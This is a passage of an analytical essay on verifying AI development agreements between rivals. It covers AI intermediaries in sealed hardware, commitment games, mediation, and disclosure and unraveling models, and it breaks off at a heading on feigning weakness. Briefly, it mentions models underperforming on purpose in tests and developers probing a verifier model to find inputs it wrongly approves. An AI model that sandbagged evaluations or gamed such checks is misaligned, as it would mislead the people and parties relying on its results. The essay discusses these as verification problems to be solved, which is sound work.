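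In the numerical example, the monitor needed a 67 percent chance of detection because successful cheating was worth 0.7 to the host. An official who thought it was worth only 0.6 would accept 50 percent, while one who thought it was worth 0.9 would insist on 80 percent. Officials can use seismographs to estimate the chance of detecting a test, but not how much a secret test would be worth to the host.

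Coe and Vaynman trace domestic quarrels over verification to the same tradeoff. Without it, they argue, both governments could have accepted whatever monitoring their most sceptical officials demanded. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, treats politics as a more independent cause. Opponents of an agreement can use real uncertainty to keep raising the standard for verification, and each increase requires more intrusive access. A limit on AI training would invite similar arguments about how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

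### Proving that nothing is hidden

Some doubt will remain however good the inspectors are. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. It can let inspectors examine one team's work, for example, but it can't easily show that no other team is doing forbidden work elsewhere. An AI intermediary has the same limitation, because it could read every file in a declared data centre and still have no evidence about an undeclared one.

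Harack and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this doubt. States declare their sites and activities, which gives inspectors specific claims to check. Other investigators, including intelligence agencies, look for omissions and inconsistencies in those declarations. Inspectors can also account for a limited resource that any violation would need, such as computing power.

Suppose a country is thought to have a million advanced AI chips, and inspectors can account for the use of 950,000. If the total is right, at most 50,000 chips are available for secret work. This doesn't prove that the country is complying, but it limits how badly it could be cheating. But the total could be too low if the country is making chips in secret.

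The remaining 50,000 chips are too few to complete a forbidden training run on schedule if it needs 200,000, but they would be enough if better algorithms later cut the requirement to 40,000. Harack and colleagues assume that such progress may be rapid and that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres. They still think states could learn to verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort to build the necessary equipment.

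## What can an AI intermediary do that open inspection cannot?

Inspectors who visit a data centre can't forget what they saw there. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile plant avoided this problem because it measured one missile stage and nothing else, but that also limited what the Americans could check. An AI intermediary might read a developer's code, training records and test results, then report a single word. It might also hold one side's secrets until the other side gives something in return, or propose terms that take account of both sides' secrets without revealing either.

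Assume that the system runs exactly as both sides agreed, that it reads the genuine files, and that nothing gets out except its report.

### A one-word verdict

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trusted capable model environment". The parties agree on an AI model, the question it will answer, the form of the inputs and a short list of permitted outputs. One of the paper's examples is the millionaires' problem from cryptography, in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Each enters a number, and the model can output only "first" or "second".

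Cryptographers can already solve that problem, with mathematical guarantees that an AI model lacks. An AI intermediary is meant for questions that nobody can reduce to a formula. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a company stores its customers' data unsafely. The model would get read-only access to the company's code and database and answer yes or no.

Suppose two AI developers agree that neither will build a model above level 8 on a ten-point capability scale. Each thinks the other's best model is equally likely to be at any level from 1 to 10. The intermediary tests both models and reports only whether both are at or below 8. The chance of a yes is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent.

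After a yes, each developer knows only that its rival's level is between 1 and 8, whereas an open inspection would have revealed the exact level. After a no, a developer that kept to the limit knows that its rival broke it. A developer that broke the limit learns nothing about its rival, because it would have received a no whatever its rival had built. A joint verdict therefore gives violators less information than separate verdicts on each developer would.

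The secrecy disappears if the developers can keep asking. A developer at level 1 that gets a yes could learn its rival's exact level with three more questions, first asking whether both are at or below 4, then 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues want the model to be stateless, keeping nothing from one session to the next. A stateless model can't detect that someone is narrowing down an answer across sessions, so the parties have to limit the number of questions some other way.

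Even one answer can give a rival valuable information. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI* that during the Second World War, just knowing that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. A verdict that a developer has passed level 8 would likewise show its rival that level 8 can be passed.

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why a narrow proof can mislead. A buyer who wants a forklift could end up with an elephant if the seller proves only that the product lifts 10,000 pounds and burns little fuel. A limit on computing power could fail in the same way if a developer stayed under it and reached the forbidden capability with better algorithms. An intermediary that reads everything could answer a broader question, such as whether the developer is pursuing that capability by any route. But broad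 questions in ordinary language are imprecise, and the two sides may later disagree about what a "yes" answer meant.

The intermediary also has to be accurate. If it clears a compliant developer 95 percent of the time, it will wrongly fail at least one of two compliant developers in about one check out of ten. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model long since surpassed by newer ones, to check whether a network's points were coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35 percent of the time and approved 14 percent of the correct colourings. Models more often succeeded at writing a program to do the checking, which suggests that conventional software should handle the well-defined parts of an inspection.

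Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that runs small open models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that the owner's other software can't read or alter. A cleverly worded query could still get the model to put secrets in its answer, so they retrained it to resist such queries and added a second model to screen what it wrote. A yes-or-no answer would leave much less room for this kind of leak. The hardware also signs a record of which model ran, on which input and with what result. That record can show that nobody swapped the input file during the check, but not that the developer supplied the right one.

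### Secrets released only in exchange

An AI intermediary's verdict can confirm that rivals are keeping to a limit, but the rivals first have to agree on the limit. To do that, they may need to know how strong each side is, and proving strength is dangerous if the proof also reveals something else.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country doesn't know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose the first country would gain 0.1 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 0.15 from an attack on the wrong one. It would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the weak point. A strong rival therefore keeps them out, and if the first country thinks the rival is probably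 weak, it makes a low offer, which the strong rival rejects, and they go to war.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy, each side hands its decisions to a program that can read the other side's program. The program determines whether to reveal its owner's secret and what its owner will then do. In the simplest version, it checks whether the other side has submitted the agreed program. If so, both programs reveal their owners' secrets and carry out the deal. If not, it reveals nothing and keeps the other side's payoff as low as it can.

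They proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. In this theorem, an outcome can be stable if and only if it is feasible and gives each side, whatever its type, at least as much as it could secure while the others kept their secrets and tried to leave it as badly off as possible. Peaceful deals that waste nothing can pass this test, even where no ordinary negotiating procedure could guarantee peace.

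The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that a side can prove its type and can't fake the proof. In the earlier arbitrator example, a weak rival had to receive 0.6 because it could pass for a strong one. If the programs act only on proven facts, the weak rival can't pass for a strong one, and a deal could give it anything from 0.2 upwards.

The other assumption is that the owners cannot override their programs. In the example of the weak point, the two programs reveal everything, including where the weak point is. The rival is safe only because the first country's program has already ruled out an attack. If the first country could override its program, the exchange would be no safer than an open inspection. An intermediary that reported only that the rival is strong, without revealing the location, would require much less commitment from the first country. A coarse verdict like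 this is therefore better whenever someone can separate the relevant fact from the dangerous one.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no existing institution or AI system has these abilities, and they offer the theorem as an ideal for future systems. The theorem also doesn't settle which of the many stable outcomes the sides should choose, and one of those is the original outcome, with its risk of war.

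A program that cooperates only with an exact match would reject a slightly different program that behaves just as well. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates the other side's program to see whether it would cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without checking. This chance makes them slightly exploitable. If it is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

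A side that shares its program might give away the secrets written into it. One suggestion is for two AI agents to place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other completely. The copies report only their decisions and whatever each has agreed to disclose, and the box deletes everything if a copy tries to send out more.

### Bargaining inside a sealed computer

Stephenson and colleagues apply much the same idea to Arrow's problem of selling information, where the buyer wants to see the information before paying for it. They call the result an NDAI agreement, after the non-disclosure agreements it might replace. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over the price. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment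 together. If they don't, the system deletes the session.

In the model, an invention is worth 1 with the investor's help and, say, 0.4 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the investor would copy whatever he saw, so the inventor shows him nothing and keeps 0.4. The agents inside the box split the extra 0.6 equally, so the inventor gets 0.7 and the investor gets 0.3.

The agents may make mistakes, so the investor caps what his agent can spend, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the scheme keeps most of its benefits even if the agents often err, but their own figures are less encouraging. If errors are as likely to be too low as too high, half of all deals fail. With very large errors and an even split, the investor's expected gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. That is still better than nothing for an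 investor, who can look for another invention if a deal fails, but rivals in AI might start racing instead.

Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret the box could protect. They divide the secret among five hardware providers so that at least three would have to conspire to steal it. They assume a 4.4 percent chance of catching the conspirators, each of whom would then lose about $7.5 billion in business. On these "somewhat ad hoc" assumptions, the box can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. The most important secrets of a leading AI developer may well be worth more, and the providers' lost business wouldn't deter a government that forced them to hand over the secrets.

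The scheme suits a sale because the secret and the money change hands at the same moment. Two rivals could use it to trade technical information for cash or chips. It is less suited to a promise to limit next year's training runs, because neither agent can deliver that inside the box.

### Mediation that hides a proven weakness

An intermediary that knows both sides' secrets can also propose terms. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator, whose proposals either side can refuse, with an arbitrator, who can enforce a decision. Neither can check what the parties report. The paper finds that the mediator can do just as well as the arbitrator.

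In the game that Casella and colleagues ran with students, the best an arbitrator can do is award a strong player 62.5 points against a weak one when half the players are strong. A mediator can't propose this split, because the strong player would realise that the opponent was weak and fight for 70. The mediator instead mixes 70–30 and 50–50 proposals, which also average 62.5 for the strong player but keep that player unsure whether the opponent is weak.

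An AI mediator can improve on open inspection only if it talks to each side privately and keeps what it hears confidential. A weak side has more reason to admit weakness to a mediator that may conceal it than to an opponent who will exploit it. Hörner and colleagues showed that when conflict is very destructive or the uncertainty is large, the best mediation leads to less war than one or two rounds of direct talks.

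The mediator must also follow through on its threat to walk away from some pairs who both say they are strong, even though both would accept an even split. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who can't commit to this may do no better than direct talks. A fixed program might follow the rule more reliably than a diplomat, as long as nobody can restart it.

An intermediary that verifies strength itself never has to quit, because nobody can lie to it. It can also still hide a player's weakness from the opponent. With the payoffs in Casella and colleagues' game, it could propose 50–50 to every evenly matched pair and to three quarters of the mismatched ones, and 70–30 to the rest. A strong player offered an even split would then expect exactly 50 points from fighting, so it would have no reason to refuse. With open proof, a strong player always learns when its opponent is weak, and will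 then insist on at least 70.

| Half the players strong, 100 points to divide | Mediator that can't check | Open proof of strength | Intermediary that checks and keeps the result confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of conflict | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong player's average | 52.5 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Weak player's average | 43.75 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Gain from being strong | 8.75 | 20 | 5 |

These averages assume that strong players accept even splits, which many of the students refused. The intermediary could allow for this by proposing even splits to only half the mismatched pairs, so that refusing one would earn a strong player about 47 points instead of 50.

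Open proof and confidential checking by an intermediary both prevent conflict here, but they divide the benefits differently. A strong player prefers open proof and a weak one prefers confidential checking, so the choice of method is also part of what they bargain over.

An AI intermediary may also affect how much the sides arm in the first place. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, modelled two states that secretly decide whether to arm before a dispute begins. In the model, direct talks make war less likely between states with given arsenals. But this also makes arming less risky, so states are more likely to arm. Unless arming is very cheap or very expensive, the overall risk of war is higher than it would be without talks.

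Confidential mediation reduces both arming and war in their model. The mediator chooses proposals meant to remove a weak state's gain from pretending to be strong, and these also reduce the gain from becoming strong. The researchers left the effect of inspections to future work, but the bottom row of the table gives a rough idea of what it might be. If a player had to give up 10 points to become strong, doing so would be worthwhile under open proof but not under either confidential arrangement. The comparison is rough because it holds the share of strong players at one half, and that share would change as players responded. Still, two AI developers that expected an open comparison of their models before negotiations would have a reason to speed up development beforehand, and a confidential intermediary could weaken that reason.

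### Own inspectors, outsiders or a shared machine

Governments have rarely let outsiders check two-party arms control agreements. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a research sprint paper, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015. In two-party agreements, 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 percent) relied on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements with more members, 53 percent did, and the rest relied on international bodies.

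A single treaty can contain several mechanisms, so these aren't 61 independent decisions. The count also covers only agreements that states signed, so we can't tell from it whether they rejected neutral inspectors or never considered them. Each government may have trusted its own people more than anyone else's. Or it may have valued the intelligence they could collect while inspecting, in which case an intermediary that reports only one word would take away something governments want.

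A jointly built AI might overcome the first of these objections. Shumailov and colleagues argue that their system would replace trust in a human third party's honesty with trust in the limits on what the model can do. Both governments could examine the same model and test it on invented cases before giving it any real information. They could also wipe its memory after every inspection, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had seen.

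Some of these advantages have drawbacks. To confirm that the agreed model is the one running, both sides need to know its internal parameters. But a developer with a copy of the model can then experiment in private until it finds files that the model wrongly approves, as Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. It couldn't practice this way against a human inspector. If one side is much better at AI, the other may also fear that the stronger side has planted a flaw too subtle to find.

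The hardware raises a similar problem. In Duddu and He's design, everyone has to trust the manufacturer whose key signs the record, such as Intel or Nvidia. Two American companies might accept that, but China would have good reason not to, as would the United States if the chip were Chinese.

Trust matters most when one side accuses the other. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow a suspicion of cheating. An international inspectorate can publish its evidence and answer questions about it. If an AI intermediary outputs only "no", the accused side can't rebut it without opening its own files. Rivals might therefore accept such a system for routine checks sooner than for disputed ones, unless they agree on who may look inside when they disagree with its verdict.

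## If capability claims can be proved, will every developer prove them?

A joint inspection needs both rivals' consent, but a developer could prove its own capability without an agreement. It could ask an AI intermediary to test its best model and send the score to a rival government. Economists have studied a similar choice, in which a seller who knows a product's quality can prove it to buyers or keep quiet. In their simplest models, buyers learn the truth about every product, even the worst.

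### What silence reveals

Suppose an AI developer's capability is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80 on some agreed scale. Only the developer knows the figure, but it can prove the figure to a rival without giving anything up. The rival makes concessions in proportion to the capability it expects the developer to have. If it is sure the capability is 60, it concedes 60, and if it thinks 20 and 40 are equally likely, it concedes 30.

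If nobody proves anything, the rival's best guess is the average, 50. Developers at 60 and 80 can get more by proving their level, so they do. The rival then knows that a silent developer is at 20 or 40 and lowers its guess to 30. Now a developer at 40 gains from proof as well. Only a developer at 20 still has no reason to prove its level, and the rival can infer this, so that developer gets 20 with or without proof. Economists call this process unraveling.

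Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the label vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the label is blank, they should expect an empty box. The argument applies even to a monopolist.

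Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't falsify it. Applied to developers, his argument is that none will let the rival think it weaker than it is, because it can always prove its true level. The rival therefore never underestimates a developer. If it overestimated any of them, its estimates would be too high on average, and a rival that understands developers' motives won't make that mistake, so all its estimates must be correct. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out.

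If AI developers behaved like this, rivals would learn each other's capabilities without ever negotiating an inspection. The argument depends on four premises:

- Developers can prove their claims.
- Proof costs them nothing.
- The rival knows that they have proof they could show.
- Every developer wants the rival to think it more capable.

It also assumes that the rival can absorb all the evidence and will respond to small differences in it.

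### What developers can prove, and how a rival can respond

If every developer wants to look strong, a demonstration is enough proof for unraveling, because a developer with a capability level of 60 needs to prove only that its level is at least 60. Proving that a system is safe is harder, since no single test shows how it will behave later.

Grossman suggested warranties as a substitute for proof in cases like this. A car maker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can offer a warranty because anyone can see whether a car breaks down. Buyers will then suspect any maker that offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for accidents its systems cause. Between rival states, though, no court could enforce that promise, and some accidents would be too large for the developer to cover.

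Milgrom conceded that his model assumes a lot about what the buyer knows. The buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know," which a rival government usually can't do. If the rival thinks a developer may never have run the relevant test, it has less reason to assume the worst when the developer stays silent. An AI intermediary with access to the developer's test records could confirm whether there were other results, at least in the files it can see.

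Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only some of the data, in which case the salesman reports his most favourable results. Suppose a developer has run 20 comparable tests and its audience will look at only five. The developer publishes the best five. A careful reader concludes that the other 15 scores are no higher than the lowest published score, but can't tell how much lower they are. An intermediary could read all 20 results and report a combined score.

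Unraveling can also fail because the rival has only a few possible responses. A government, for example, may have to either sign a treaty or reject it. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that when the other side can only say yes or no, a strong type may not mind being grouped with weaker ones as long as the answer is yes.

In the four-level example, suppose the rival will sign only if it expects the developer's capability to be at least 60. Developers at 40, 60 and 80 could all prove only that they are "at least 40". Their average is 60, so the rival signs. The developers at 60 and 80 would gain nothing from a more exact proof, and the developer at 40 gets a treaty that the rival would have refused if it had known that developer's capability. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome here, but nothing guarantees that the developers will settle on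 it.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a seller can gain by disclosing only part of what it can prove. In one version of the paper's main example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer chooses the premium version, which she does if she expects quality of at least 0.75. With full disclosure, she chooses it a quarter of the time. If the seller reveals only whether quality is above 0.5, she expects 0.75 on average when it is, so she chooses the premium version half the time. An AI intermediary that reports one word could create the same problem if the developer chooses which question it answers. The rival should therefore insist on a question that matches its own decision, such as whether capability is at least 60.

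### What exposed secrets do to disclosure

Proving capability usually harms a developer somewhat, because it may have to expose secrets. Suppose this loss is 15, in the same units as the rival's concessions. A developer at 80 would have 65 left after proving its level, more than the 50 it would get if everyone stayed silent. A developer at 60 would have only 45 left, so it stays silent at first. But once developers at 80 have disclosed, the rival's estimate of a silent developer falls to 40, so a developer at 60 discloses too.

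The estimate then falls to 30. A developer at 40 would have 25 left after disclosing, so it prefers to stay silent, and so does a developer at 20. The process stops there, and the rival cannot tell the two apart.

An intermediary that reports only the score reduces what a developer loses by proving its capability. If that loss falls below 10, a developer at 40 has more than 30 left after disclosing, so it discloses. The rival then knows that any silent developer is at 20.

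| Developer's true level | Payoff if proof is free | Payoff if proof costs 15 | Payoff if proof costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 65 | 72 |
| 60 | 60 | 45 | 52 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 (silent) | 32 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 (silent) | 20 (silent) |

Cheaper proof helps every developer except the weakest, which loses 10 because it can no longer pass for a developer at 40. The weakest developer therefore has a reason to oppose a better intermediary, even one it would never use.

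At a cost of 15, a developer's choice also depends on what it expects the rival to believe. If a developer at 40 expects the rival to assume from the start that any silent developer is at 20, it will disclose, because disclosing leaves it with 25 and silence gets it only 20. The rival's assumption is then correct. Whenever the cost is between 10 and 20, disclosure and silence by a developer at 40 are both stable outcomes, so a rival with a firm reputation for scepticism might get that developer to disclose without any improvement in technology. Below 10, a developer at 40 discloses regardless of what the rival assumed at first.

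The developer must also gain from its proof. In the earlier bargaining example, a strong rival gained nothing from proof when the proposer set the terms, so even a tiny loss from providing it would keep the rival silent. With an even split of the surplus, the rival would accept a loss of up to 0.1 to provide proof. Voluntary disclosure therefore depends on both how the sides will bargain afterwards and how well the intermediary protects secrets.

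### When a developer would rather look weak

The premise that everyone wants to look more capable is the hardest to accept for AI. A developer that looks strong can raise more money and may deter a hostile rival. But it may also attract regulation or sabotage, or alarm its rival into rushing to catch up.

If every developer wanted to look weak, unraveling would start with the weakest and would require proof of weakness. The developer at 20 would prove its level first, followed by those at 40 and 60, and the rival would assume that a silent developer was at 80. But a demonstration can't provide that proof, because the model may have underperformed on purpose or the developer may have a better one elsewhere. If developers can prove only "at least" claims, a weak one can't distinguish itself from a strong one that is keeping quiet, so all of them stay silent and the rival's estimate remains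 50.

An intermediary could help more when developers want to look weak than when they want to look strong, because a developer can't convincingly show weakness unless someone examines its training records and other models.

Developers might also want to mislead in different directions, some to seem more capable and others less. Early work on disclosure mostly avoided this possibility. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies players who can make provable statements to each other before a game begins. It gives conditions under which all players reveal everything, and examples where they don't. Its argument, like Milgrom's, relies on every type preferring to be mistaken for a higher one. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extends the result to cases where the response a player most wants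 from the other side depends on its own type.

*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a more general rule. If there is a type of developer that no other type wants to be mistaken for, the rival can assume that any silent developer is of that type, and nobody will gain by staying silent. The rival must also be able to respond this way to vague claims such as "at least 40", so among the types that fit the claim, there must be one that none of the others wants to imitate. There always is one if the wishes to imitate never form a loop, as they would if two types each wanted to be mistaken for the other. Each type also needs evidence that separates it from the types that want to imitate it.

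The smallest loop has two types that each want to pass for the other. Suppose a weak developer wants to look strong to discourage pressure from its rival, and a strong one wants to look weak to avoid sabotage. Each gets 4 if the rival knows the truth, 8 if the rival believes the opposite, and 6 if the rival thinks both are equally likely. Whichever type the rival assumed silent developers to be, the other type would stay silent. If both types are equally likely at the start, both stay silent, because silence gives them 6 and proof gives them 4, even if an intermediary could prove the truth for free and reveal nothing else.

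Different motives don't always create a loop. Suppose a developer at 20 wants to pass for 40, a developer at 80 wants to pass for 60, and developers at 40 and 60 are happy to be known for what they are. As long as the developer at 80 would rather look like an 80 than a 20, nobody wants to pass for 20. The rival can then assume that a silent developer is at 20, so everyone else will disclose. Hagenbach and colleagues find that full disclosure is possible when players want to look only slightly more average than they are, or when they want to look more extreme, with strong players exaggerating their strength and weak players their weakness.

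For AI, then, the important question is whether leaders and laggards would want to swap reputations. A laggard that depends on investors might be glad to pass for the leader. The leader would have to weigh the customers and deterrence it would lose by looking like a laggard against the benefit of a calmer rival. The answer may differ between a company and a secret government project, which doesn't need to attract customers.

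A developer's motives conflict partly because it has several audiences. It may want to look strong to investors and harmless to regulators, and a public announcement reaches both. An intermediary could report to each audience separately, so that the developer would consistently want to look strong in one report and harmless in the other. This works only if the reports don't leak, and it doesn't help when both motives concern the same rival, since a show of strength may either deter that rival or lead it to race.

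Rivals could instead make the test compulsory, so that developers couldn't stay silent. Shishkin and colleagues note that when disclosure is voluntary, many poor products can be grouped with good ones, which hurts the buyer. But a developer that would prefer to stay silent after seeing its results may also refuse to agree to compulsory tests beforehand.

### What people and companies disclose in practice

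Even where everyone wants to look better, people disclose less than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which players with private information could reveal or withhold it. They tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news. Many of the receiving players weren't sceptical enough about information they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld information had correctly predicted this.

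In the four-level example, if a rival never lowered its estimate of silent developers below 50, those at 20 and 40 could stay silent, and the rival would overestimate them by 20 points on average. Governments employ analysts whose job is to be suspicious, so they may do better than the players in the laboratory experiments, or they may err in the other direction by reading too much into silence. They will get little of the feedback that corrected the players' mistakes, because they may not find out for years what a rival developer was hiding.

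Disclosure by AI companies provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the companies each year on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Scores for the 13 companies in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

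The researchers changed many of the criteria in 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall in the average doesn't only reflect changes in companies' behaviour. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't in 2025.

Companies may also leave out information because they haven't made the effort to compile it. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

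The index gives a company no points for information it doesn't disclose, much as Milgrom's buyer would. This hasn't led every company to disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, similarly concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, were more open than the rest. This may be because their customers ask harder questions, although Wan and colleagues' scores can't confirm that.

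The index is only an indirect test of unraveling, because it covers what companies tell the public rather than what they could prove to a rival, and much of it has nothing to do with capability. Still, the pattern is roughly what disclosure costs would produce. Companies usually publish the results of capability tests, which help sell their models. They reveal least about training data and computing power, which competitors could learn from, and about how people use the models after release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and safety.

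Even the capability results are hard for outsiders to check. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce their tests, and only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen the questions may score well without being very capable, so every developer wants its overlap to look small. If developers could prove their overlap without any drawback and readers were sceptical, the developer with the least overlap would publish its figure and others would follow. Today, a developer might have to open its training data to outsiders to prove its figure. An AI intermediary could instead compare the data with the test questions and report only the percentage that matched.

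## When is it better to keep a rival guessing?

A developer that could prove its capability for free, without exposing any other secret, might still refuse because it decided before negotiations began that it would do better if its rival couldn't tell how strong the developer is.

The earlier bargaining example assumed that the rival was equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose instead that the proposer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival is strong. As before, a strong rival accepts 0.6 or more, a weak one accepts 0.2 or more, and conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Offering 0.2 gives the proposer 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 on average, while the safe offer of 0.6 leaves it 0.4. The proposer therefore offers 0.6, both kinds of rival accept, and there is no conflict. A weak rival gets three times what it would get if the proposer knew it was weak.

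With a verifier, a strong rival would still get 0.6, but a weak one would get 0.2. The rival's expected payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the proposer's would rise from 0.4 to 0.48. The verifier would only move 0.08 from the rival to the proposer, without preventing any conflict. The proposer can't gain by paying the rival to consent, because the rival would want at least 0.08, which is all the proposer gains. Strong rivals won't start the unraveling by volunteering for verification, since they get 0.6 either way.

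Sometimes the holder of private information values keeping it secret more than anything a rival would offer in exchange for it. This may explain why some information stays secret even when it would be easy to prove. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to reveal what they have. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck simply showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria.

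### Arming in secret

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show one way the 80 percent in the example could arise. They start with two states that have no private information. Each invests in its military, and then they bargain. In a large class of such models, the states have reasons to keep each other guessing about how much they invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

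Meirowitz and colleagues make the main argument in a footnote to their study of mediation, where they explain why secret arming can't coexist with guaranteed peace. If states armed in secret and everyone was sure that war would not follow, any of them could quietly spend the money on something else and still get the same settlement.

In one version of the bargaining example, the rival starts out weak and can secretly become strong at a cost of 0.1. It would not arm if the proposer always offered 0.6, but it would arm, refuse and fight if the proposer always offered 0.2. In the only stable outcome, the rival arms two thirds of the time and the proposer makes the safe offer of 0.6 three quarters of the time. An unarmed rival then expects 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as an armed rival gets after paying for its weapons. The proposer expects 0.4 from either offer, and one case in six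 ends in conflict.

With a perfect verifier, an unarmed rival gets 0.2 and an armed one gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the rival always arms. Conflict disappears, but the rival still gets 0.5 and the proposer 0.4. The extra spending on weapons uses up everything the two sides save by not fighting.

Both could do better if the proposer promised an unarmed rival 0.55 and kept 0.45. But the rival knows the proposer could break this promise after the inspection, so it arms.

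### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) builds a fuller model of the same difficulty. A small power can try to develop weapons of mass destruction but may fail. It can also admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. A big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who won't attack, a hawk who will attack whatever the inspectors find, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

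If inspections reveal everything, the small power always tries to arm, because an opportunistic big power would attack it if it had no weapons. If the small power can keep inspectors out, the opportunist's doubt about whether it is armed gives it some protection, so it tries to arm less often unless weapons are cheap. By doing without inspections, the big power in effect commits itself not to exploit a weakness it can't see.

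In the model, a small power that has succeeded in arming may have reason not to reveal it. There is a small chance that its leader is "crazy" and might pass the weapons to terrorists. Such a leader values the weapons more in peacetime than an ordinary leader does, and so has more to gain from revealing them if that prevents an attack. The big power might therefore take a revelation as a sign that it faces this kind of leader, and attack. Permanent ambiguity and full disclosure are both stable outcomes.

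Whether ambiguity or full inspection is better for the big power depends on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even under full inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and an opportunist would rather know whether the small power has succeeded. At intermediate costs, doves, hawks and opportunists all prefer ambiguity. The small power may not, because some opportunists will attack it by mistake when proof of its weapons would have deterred them.

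*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) takes a more favourable view of transparency. In their model, peace prevails when everyone can see a state's military investments, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making them. If the state can hide them, its adversaries may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the adversary wants to stop a state from becoming strong, so a state that isn't arming gains from proving it. But the same proof is dangerous in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where an opportunist wants to take advantage of weakness. Before asking a weaker AI power to open its laboratories, one would want to know whether it expects the stronger power to be trying to prevent its rise or exploit its weakness.

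### Feigning weakness

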